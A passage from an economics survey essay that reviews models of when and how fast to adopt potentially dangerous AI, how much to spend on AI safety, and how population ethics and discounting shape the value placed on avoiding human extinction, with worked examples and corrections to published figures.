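The planner adopts at once. Now suppose the technology becomes twice as capable by the second period, so that the benefit is 2, the damage is 14 and the net loss is 12. Adopting at once is worth 1 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 1.4, and waiting is worth 1.6. The planner now waits, even though the technology is more promising, because the possible damage has doubled while the planner still gives up only one period of early benefits by waiting.

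Acemoglu and Lensman prove a version of this for the full model and illustrate it with an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 4 percent. They report that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Their formula also gives the earlier dates:

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
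|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors | Year 43 | Year 59 |

So the better technology is adopted sooner, in the safest sectors, but then spreads more slowly because its growth rate is closer to the discount rate. Permanent damage that grows at 2.6 percent a year is as bad as 71 years of today's damage, and at 3.8 percent it is as bad as 500 years.

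That makes the illustration fragile. With a discount rate of 5 percent instead of 4, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. The paradox also requires damage larger than the technology's whole output in a sector. When the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement speeds up adoption.

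Private firms adopt too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. In the two-period example with the improving technology, a firm that bears half the damage values immediate adoption at 2.1 and waiting at 1.6, so it adopts immediately when the planner would wait. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to adopt.

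A tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that firms ignore would fix both problems, but the government would need to know that damage for each sector. A single tax rate can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the government bars the most dangerous ones until the technology has a longer safe record.

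### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, on the ground that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Joshua Gans, who had earlier modelled the paperclip apocalypse, calls this "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in a journal in 2025), he instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so nobody can discover a harm until somebody uses it.

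If people can also stop using AI when it proves harmful, the planner should adopt it everywhere or not at all. Suppose the damage is four times the benefit. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If the planner instead learns after one period whether AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, the limit rises to 39 percent. (The formula printed in the 2024 draft would give 61 percent because of a sign error, but the welfare calculation beside it supports 39.) Between 25 and 39 percent, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether to continue.

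The result is less clear when adoption is permanent. A planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere adopts slightly less, while one who would have adopted none may adopt a small amount to learn from it.

How much a small trial teaches turns out to matter as much as whether use is necessary. In the two-period example with the improving technology, the planner's options are worth:

| How people learn | Adopt everywhere now | Try it in a tenth of sectors | Wait |
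|---|---|---|---|
| News comes with time | 1.4 | 1.58 | 1.6 |
| Only use reveals harm, and a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Only use reveals harm, but a small trial is enough | 1.4 | 1.58 | 0 |

Waiting has no value in the last two rows because the planner learns nothing before the second period, and a 20 percent chance of losing 12 outweighs an 80 percent chance of gaining 2. In the middle row, which follows Gans's assumption, the trial is nearly useless because finding no harm in a tenth of the economy barely changes the estimated risk. If a small trial is enough, there is no need to adopt everywhere. Gans's own advice was closer to the bottom row. Gans's opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) argued against a pause and for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

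Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, built their model around such trials. The chance that a trial produces information is (users ÷ users needed for certainty)^α, with α below 1. For a trial with 1 percent of the users needed for certainty, that chance is 10 percent if α = ½ and 63 percent if α = 0.1. Nobody has measured α for AI, and it presumably differs greatly between, say, a tool for fraud and a slow change in how people argue about politics.

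In the 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, and that the best practical policy combined testing with liability for harm. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro et al. (2026) instead recommend compulsory testing followed by approval or withdrawal, and find that this achieves the social optimum. Taxes fail because developers are more optimistic than society and don't reveal their true beliefs. A tax on harm doesn't deter developers who don't expect to cause any. An upfront tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be pessimists. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as the kind of trial their model predicts.

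### A limit on speed

A regulator may not know how developers learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer learns in private. Their policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a hard quota at which development must stop. Below the quota, the developer's decisions respond fully to what it discovers. A developer that stands to gain more from development than society does will stop only when society should want it to stop too. The quota guards against a developer that is always just optimistic enough to continue when society would rather it stopped. Regulators can move the quota as they learn more.

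*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. People learn by doing, as developers scale the technology up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Scaling up is risky because developers cannot reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits. The two can also interact, since a side effect of large-scale use may take years to appear.

The regulator first works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows and will learn. It then uses that path to cap adoption in each period, revising the cap as it learns. The developer may go more slowly and pays no tax below the cap. In the example, such a rule might allow the technology in a tenth of the economy in the first period and, if no harm appeared, in all of it in the second.

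Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result across everything the developer might privately learn, even if the regulator is also unsure how far the developer's interests differ from society's. The proof starts with a developer that knows exactly what the regulator knows. The regulator can then do no better than choose the path itself, which sets an upper limit on any guarantee. The harder step is to show that a better-informed developer never makes society worse off under the cap. Such a developer departs from the cap only by going more slowly, and only when caution is worth more than the profits it gives up.

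The second theorem is about time-consistency, which means that the regulator never has reason to replace a policy halfway through, whatever has happened so far. With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee in the first theorem. A policy that paid the developer to move closer to the cap would not be time-consistent, because the regulator would later do better by removing the payment and letting a cautious developer stop early. Penalizing the developer for reaching the cap would weaken the guarantee.

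Neither theorem gives a number for the cap, which depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. The guarantee offers no protection if that estimate is badly wrong. The model also has a single developer with no rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

### A harm that nobody survives

Learning is valuable in these models because somebody can act on bad news. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, half the sectors go back to the old technology after the disaster. In Gans's model, the planner stops using AI. Neither response is possible after human extinction, and Gans explicitly sets aside fears of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence.

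Each year of safe use makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so the annual risk of catastrophe falls. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, that risk starts at 20 percent × 5 percent = 1 percent, the same as in Jones's first model, and drops to 0.4 percent after 20 safe years. The total risk cannot exceed the initial 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, whereas a constant annual risk would eventually make catastrophe certain. But people can get this evidence of safety only by using the technology and taking the risk. If AI can kill everyone only once it is running, years spent without it provide no evidence about whether it would.

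Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider an irreversible release. Their two-stage policy then becomes a single decision: allow the technology if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. This is close to Jones's one-off gamble. They get this result by giving the second period no weight, which rules out any benefit from postponing the decision. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, irreversibility can be the best reason to postpone, provided that evidence arrives in the meantime.

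That evidence would have to come from something people survive, such as laboratory tests or smaller accidents. Gans notes that laboratory results are useful when a technology behaves in the world as it did in the laboratory, and less useful when the harm depends on how people respond to it. If there are no such warnings before a disaster, the absence of disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo made this point in 2024 about harms that are "lumpy and extreme", such as an engineered pandemic. They argued that the absence of disaster makes developers steadily more optimistic, and that without a hard quota the loss to society has no limit. Yet their 2026 paper judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development "seems premature" in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That is reasonable evidence about misuse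 and disinformation, but applying it to extinction repeats the optimism they warned about in 2024.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model to include a benefit of waiting that doesn't depend on surviving a disaster. A harmful technology can become safe while society waits, because researchers find technical solutions or governments build institutions. The chance of this is the same or lower when the technology is already operating at a larger scale. Both theorems still hold when the regulator includes this chance in its plan.

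Suppose instead that the harmful technology in the two-period example kills everyone in the second period, without warning, and that the loss is still 12. Adopting at once is worth 1 + 1.6 − 2.4 = 0.2, while waiting is worth 0 because the planner learns nothing from it. If safety researchers have a 50 percent chance of repairing a harmful technology during the wait, the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.6. The planner then waits, even though nobody will know whether the repair was needed or whether it worked.

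## 2020 to 2025: pandemic economics and the price of safety

In 2025, Jones asked how much a planner should spend to make AI safer, using a method that economists had applied to Covid-19 in 2020.

In the spring of 2020, governments had to decide how much economic activity to give up to slow the virus. Epidemiologists forecast the deaths with models of infection, and economists priced those deaths with the value of a statistical life. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked what share of one year's consumption society would give up to avoid all of them. Their first approximation is

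share given up ≈ δ × v × LE

Here δ is the share of the population that would die, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and LE is the number of years the victims would otherwise have lived. A model from Imperial College London implied that 0.81 percent of people would die if nobody took precautions. The victims had 14.5 years left on average, and v was 6, so multiplying the three gives 70.5 percent.

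This treats the last dollar given up as no more painful than the first. With γ = 2, giving up a share a of a year's consumption lowers welfare by a/(1 − a), which rises steeply as a grows. Setting that equal to 0.705 gives a share of 41 percent. With a lower death rate of 0.44 percent, which Hall and colleagues took from antibody tests in Indiana, the share is 28 percent.

Other economists using similar methods got very different totals. Hall and colleagues' 41 percent came to $6.1 trillion, while Luigi Zingales got $65 trillion by assuming more deaths and 50 years of life lost per victim. Even the lower figure is an upper limit, because it is the most society would pay to prevent every death, which no lockdown could do.

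### Jones's budget for AI safety

Jones began by comparing AI risk with the pandemic, in which the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP and Covid killed roughly 0.3 percent of Americans. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations and that nobody thinks 4 percent was the ideal amount. The 0.3 percent died despite the precautions, so that figure measures the risk that remained, while the comparison should use the risk that people avoided by giving up output. Some of the output was also lost to illness and broken supply chains, which protected nobody, and many of the people who lost their jobs had no choice. But the comparison also understates the case for spending on AI safety, because extinction would destroy far more years of life per death. A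 typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, nearly three times as many as the average Covid victim had.

The direct calculation does not need the pandemic. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 that each person would pay to remove a 1 percent risk of death is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. But that is the price of removing the risk completely. Jones therefore added a formula for what money can achieve, which amounts to

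remaining risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a share φ of the risk, and the first year of GDP spent removes a share ξ of that removable part. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk to 0.75 percent, spending two cuts it to 0.625 percent, and no amount brings it below 0.5 percent.

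The danger strikes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Until then the planner divides income between consumption, c, and safety, x, and stops adding to safety when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of an extra unit of consumption today. The right side is the fall in risk from an extra unit of safety spending, multiplied by the discounted value of the life that people would have after the danger has passed. Jones also rearranges this condition into a shortcut:

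safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones guesses it is at least 0.01. With a 1 percent risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 1.8 percent.

Optimal spending is much higher in the full model, at 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years under the baseline values. Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger strikes from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very low or spending could do little to reduce it.

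These results count only people alive today. Jones also tried adding one future generation of the same size, valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Baseline spending then rises to 29.5 percent of GDP, and 84 percent of the simulations justify spending at least 1 percent.

### A mismatch in the units

Jones's assumptions do not justify spending this much. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones estimates that people would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate all the risk that money can remove.

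The model measures costs and benefits in different units. One unit of income stands for ten years of GDP, since spending all of it buys ten years' GDP worth of safety. But Jones enters the discounted value of future life as about 120, which is a number of single years. In ten-year units it would be 12. Solving the model both ways gives these annual budgets, as shares of GDP:

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Jones's formula | With matching units |
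|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Jones's 15.8 percent is therefore the right budget for a 10 percent risk. If the risk is below about 2.4 percent, a planner who counts only people alive today should spend nothing, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With matching units, spending is worthwhile in only about 15 percent of the simulations, but that share rises to about half if the risk could be as high as 10 percent.

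The case for a very large budget still holds if we accept the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but it fails at 1 percent under the baseline assumptions. Yet in an interview with Gilson (2026), published by Stanford's business school, Jones said that even a 1 percent risk would justify economically large measures, and suggested spending at least $310 billion a year, or 1 percent of American GDP.

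The shortcut's estimate also shrinks when the units match, from 1.8 to about 0.18 percent of GDP, or $56 billion a year. It is still positive where the full model gives zero, because the shortcut assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the risk by the same proportion however small the budget, which makes the first few dollars extremely productive. In the full model, the first dollar achieves only slightly more than the billionth. The choice between these assumptions matters a great deal when actual spending is close to zero, and no data exist to settle it.

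### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a similar case without a growth model. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost up to $400 billion over a decade, with at most $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. They assume it would take 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

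The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount the benefit at 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive. Under the assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

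Their conclusion depends on the package reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend this, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the present as far as anyone can tell, and argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgement. Under Jones's baseline assumption about how effective spending is, $400 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much, and the package would fail the test.

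The evidence is better for the pandemic measures. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and by one estimate Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. There is no such record for AI on which to base a similar calculation.

Shulman and Thornley also had a political reason for leaving future generations out of the main calculation. American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis to set safety rules, so a government could adopt the argument without accepting a new moral theory. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to people not yet born could require sacrifices that voters would reject.

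### From small risks to extinction

American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Such studies often involve a risk of about one in 10,000 a year, and Jones extends the result to a risk a hundred times as large.

With Hall and colleagues' correction, someone with γ = 2 who values the rest of life at 180 years of consumption would give up 64 percent of one year's consumption to remove a 1 percent risk, compared with 180 percent without it. If they could spread the payments over ten years, they would give up about 15 percent a year, or 1.5 years of consumption in total. The larger risk is therefore manageable as long as people can pay gradually.

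Accounting for everyone dying at once is harder. Economists can infer from wages how much extra pay workers want for a risk to themselves when their families and society would carry on without them. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, but it would also end everything people hoped would outlast them. Jones treats extinction as the sum of the individual deaths.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubted that it values avoiding extinction the way Jones does. She looked at what the United States has spent on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimated that the programme cost about $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the asteroid risk. Over ten years, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for people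 facing the danger a decade from now.

People may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation fits the polling better, since only 9 percent of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Either way, the asteroid budget is better evidence of what Congress is likely to spend on AI than of what it ought to spend. Much of the benefit of preventing extinction also goes to other countries, which was Shulman's objection to Aschenbrenner's model. Chevalier contrasts this with a vaccine, which a government can give to its own citizens first.

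The planner also has to choose a budget without knowing the risk. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised this problem in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, along with the possibility that a planner should prepare for the worst plausible probability. In each of Jones's simulations, the planner already knows the risk and the effectiveness of spending, so averaging the simulated budgets does not solve the problem. With matching units, a planner choosing one budget for all the simulations would spend nothing if the risk lies between 0 and 2 percent, and about 4 percent of GDP if it could be as high as 10 percent.

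### Actual spending

Global spending on reducing existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that DT Next reported. Jones's minimum of 1 percent of American GDP is about 3,000 times as much.

Spending has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation and the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its 2024 figure exceeds McAleese's worldwide total, presumably because it covers a wider range of work. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from 2026, gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Those totals are rough because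 they count some grants twice, include some money for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research. They still suggest that the gap between spending and Jones's minimum has narrowed to a factor of about 170.

Money may no longer be the main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years and that very few advisers can find and check projects. A recruiter has reason to emphasize the shortage, but Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, reached a similar conclusion with a scenario model. In its base case, donors could provide $6.8 billion in 2028, but the field could responsibly use only $0.9 billion, and capacity does not catch up until 2033. These figures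 depend on guesses about how rich and generous a few donors will be. Even $6.8 billion is about 2% of Jones's minimum.

Safety spending is also difficult to separate from the development of AI. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI, and some would slow them down. The cost would then include lost or delayed growth, which Jones's safety budget leaves out.

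Jones's formula also assumes that extra spending never increases the danger. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter noted that people working to reduce the risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

Another commenter objected that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package would cost about $80,000 per life saved worldwide. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans would pay for their own safety, so it cannot show that AI safety is the best use of a charitable donation.

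At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans, $1.8 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in two million. An annual budget of $310 billion would have to lower that chance by about one in 11,000 each year.

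## Welfare economists on who counts when humanity may end

Counting just one future generation makes Jones's planner spend far more on safety, and many more generations could follow. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, the welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2018) quotes Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives, about 60,000 for each person now alive.

Economists usually compare outcomes for the same people. If a new road would help some people and hurt others, an economist can ask how much each would pay to have it or stop it. If humanity went extinct, most of the potential losers would be people who were never born. Nobody can ask them what survival is worth, and philosophers disagree about whether they lose anything. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, note that the price of avoiding extinction resembles the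 value of a statistical life algebraically, but measures what society would pay to add people to a population rather than to lengthen existing lives.

### Three ways to count the loss

Jones's baseline adds up what living people would pay for their own survival. Future generations count in such a sum only if living people would also pay something for them.

A planner can instead add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, discounted for time. Under this approach, called the total view, if a generation never exists, the loss is the welfare it would have had.

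Other views give less credit for numbers. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds some threshold. On the average view, only the average welfare of all the people who ever live matters. Méjean and colleagues fit these into one formula:

N^(β−1) × the sum, over everybody who lives, of [u(c) − u(c̄)]

N is the number of people who ever live, and c̄ is the threshold, written as a level of consumption. When β is 1, the formula gives the total view, or the critical-level view if the threshold is high. When β is 0, it gives the average view.

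Suppose people now alive have a welfare of 6 each, and extinction would prevent one more generation of the same size. Leaving aside the deaths themselves, the loss is:

| View | Next generation would have had 6 | Next generation would have had 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people who care only about themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Halfway between total and average (β = ½) | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Critical level, with a threshold of 5 | 1 | 3 |
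| Average | 0 | 1 |

On the average view, extinction is a loss only because later people would have been better off than earlier ones. With a critical level of 7, a generation with a welfare of 6 would make the world worse, so its absence would count as a gain.

On the total view, the discount rate decides how much all this matters. Take a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction, a constant population and Jones's $250,000 for a year of life:

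| Who counts | Future at stake, in years of present welfare | Share of it in the next 40 years | Value of removing the risk, per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, with 40 years left each | 40 | 100% | $100,000 |
| Everyone, ρ = 2% | 50 | 55% | $125,000 |
| Everyone, ρ = 0.1% | 1,000 | 4% | $2.5 million |

At a discount rate of 2 percent, including every future generation adds only a quarter to the first figure, so an economist who uses that rate has largely settled who counts without doing any population ethics. At 0.1 percent, the value is 20 times higher and exceeds 60 years of average consumption. Nobody could pay that, so in practice the planner would keep spending until money stopped reducing the risk or people became painfully poor.

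Adding a critical level reverses much of this. If the critical level is half of today's consumption, then under log utility a future year at today's living standard counts for 0.69 instead of 6, and the 1,000 years fall to about 115.

### Discounting consumption and discounting welfare

Ng (2011), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, complained that climate economists were arguing about the discount rate for consumption and had largely neglected extinction. Ng accepted a high rate for consumption, equal to the market interest rate of perhaps 3 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, $10,000 a year starting in 201 years and lasting forever is worth $11.56 today. But Ng argued that welfare should be discounted only for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it. Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, put that chance at 0.01 percent a year or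 less. At a discount rate of 0.01 percent, 98 percent of the value of the future lies more than 200 years away.

Stern included a fixed extinction risk in his discount rate. Ng illustrates the problem with this using the example of a house that may burn down in a bushfire. The danger gives the owner less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the brush around the house.

One of Ng's examples compares growth of 1.5 percent a year with growth of 1.4 percent and a safer environment. After 300 years, people are 87 times as rich as today on the faster path and 65 times as rich on the slower one. Ng thinks the safer path is the obvious choice, and for the people living then it nearly is. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, the slower path is better for them if it raises the chance that they exist by more than about 0.06 percent. Under log utility the figure is closer to 3 percent, which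 would be a large effect for an environmental policy.

Ng's argument depends mostly on the very low rate, which assumes that humanity will last about 10,000 years on average if it behaves sensibly for the next century or two. This is the "time of perils" assumption that Thorstad questioned. Ng applied the argument to AI without much conviction. In 2018, before today's language models, Ng thought machines were far from being able to improve themselves and suggested leaving most of the problem for later. Ng also thought that replacing people with machines capable of more welfare might count as progress.

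Many economists reject rates like Ng's because they want a planner whose choices fit observed interest rates. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (2014; journal version 2015), Bommier, Lanz and Zuber found that such a planner can still put an enormous value on survival.

The standard planner adds up discounted welfare year by year. Bommier and colleagues compare this with a planner who has no pure time preference but dislikes gambling with the total. If S is all the welfare people enjoy before the collapse, this second planner values that history at

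(1 − e^(−εS)) ÷ ε

where a higher ε means more aversion to risk. Each further unit of welfare adds less than the last, so a collapse that comes early hurts more than an equally large delay helps.

With constant consumption and a constant hazard, the two planners can have the same discount rate. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the discount rate is 2 percent, the standard planner has a pure time preference of 1.9 percent and values the future at 50 years of present welfare. The risk-averse planner reaches the same discount rate through ε but values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare. This planner would give up more for the future because extra consumption today matters to it mainly in histories that end soon, and few do when the hazard is low.

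Bommier and colleagues put both planners into a climate model in which tripling greenhouse gases adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of collapse. The standard planner barely changes its policy, while the risk-averse one keeps the gases below double their pre-industrial level. With a hazard 100 times larger, the standard planner behaves much as the risk-averse one does with the smaller hazard. If pure time preference is only 0.1 percent, the two planners nearly agree.

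A planner with this aversion would rather lose a tenth of the population for certain than take a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone. Whether society should have it is disputed on ethical grounds. Marc Fleurbaey, one of Méjean's co-authors, has defended something closer to the opposite preference, because a planner may dislike the inequality between those who die and those who survive. Bommier and colleagues take no side, but they object to a standard formula that excludes the question to simplify the algebra.

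### Inequality between generations

Méjean and colleagues set pure time preference to zero. They compare business as usual, a 3°C limit on warming and a 2°C limit. The yearly extinction hazard starts at 0.1 percent and rises with each degree of warming above the first.

Their planner's aversion to inequality between generations is the same curvature parameter γ that measures risk aversion elsewhere. More aversion to inequality can strengthen or weaken the case for preventing extinction when the benefit to future people is existing at all. If the benefit were only extra consumption, more aversion would weaken the case, because the people who pay are poorer than the people who would benefit.

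Suppose future people are ten times as rich as people today, and the threshold is half of today's consumption. The value of one year of a future person's life, measured in years of today's consumption, has two parts:

| γ | From the threshold up to today's standard | From today's standard to ten times it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
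| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

As γ rises, the planner cares less about how rich future people are and more about lifting them clear of the threshold. The first effect dominates at low values of γ and the second at high ones. The published version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, makes the same point in terms of utility. A higher γ shrinks both the utility lost through today's sacrifice and the utility gained from a lower risk, so the net effect depends on which shrinks faster.

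In the simulations, too, the planner is least strict at middle values of γ. With a small weight on population size (β = 0.1) and a hazard that rises by 0.0003 percentage points per degree, the planner chooses the 2°C limit when γ is 1 or less, 3°C when it is 1.5 or 2, and 2°C again when it is 2.5 or more. Méjean and colleagues suggest that people with opposite views about inequality could therefore form a coalition for strict climate policy.

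These disagreements matter only when the hazard is very small. Once each degree of warming adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual hazard, the planner chooses 2°C at every value of β and γ in their main results. Jones's AI hazard of 1 percent a year is a hundred times that, but the result doesn't directly apply to AI, because giving up AI might cost much more than cutting emissions.

### Counting only people now alive

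In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and reaches a much bolder conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

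In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If AI reduced everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching AI at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent falls to 44 percent in the same model with a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses as a medium value. Bostrom also says the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. Without discounting, a launch certain to kill 19 people in every 20 would then be acceptable, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models allow for diminishing returns to extra years. Bostrom also discusses giving priority to the worst off, which tends to favour an earlier launch because the old, the sick and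 the poor have less to lose from taking the risk and less time to wait.

Waiting may also make AI safer. The table below starts from a 50 percent risk from AI. The middle columns use Bostrom's formula without discounting. The last two columns are for a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives and who faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes until the launch. Binder's 2021 forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models the same trade-off between the risk from AI and the risk from other causes.

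| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for living people | Risk at launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3.4% | 8 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3 years | 0.04% |

If safety improves quickly, the two planners launch a few years apart. If it improves slowly, the first launches at even odds, while the second waits longer than anyone now alive will live. By waiting, the second planner sacrifices people who die before the launch. At today's rate, more than two billion people would die during a 38-year wait.

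Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study. In the more detailed models, the best course is therefore often to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by pushing the work into secret military projects.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't settle what the world should do, and Bostrom doesn't present it that way. In the paper's online post, he explained that the original plan included an analysis of what would minimise existential risk, and that this part might never get done. Anyone who gives future people substantial weight needs that analysis too in order to decide what the world should do.

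AI growth theorists have mostly adopted the total view rather than its alternatives. Jones's planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* counts added people in full, which is part of why longer lives could justify a 91 percent risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an argument for special aversion to shared dangers, but their planner adds up discounted welfare in the standard way. The blogger harsimony came closer to Méjean's formula than they did, in the version where each additional person adds less.

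Economists have some good reasons to count only living people, as Jones did in the main estimates of safety spending. Living people make choices that economists can observe, and economists trust what people pay more than what they say in surveys or what a formula for happiness implies. Ng explains that traditional economics only ranks outcomes and avoids measuring amounts of welfare, while a decision about extinction requires comparing the whole value of a life with the value of an extra dollar. Shulman and Thornley's political reason, that voters might reject a case based on the unborn, also applies.

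Ng replies that observed choices are unreliable too, because people are often badly informed and not fully rational. He would combine all three kinds of evidence, but none of them can establish whether a person who never exists has lost anything.

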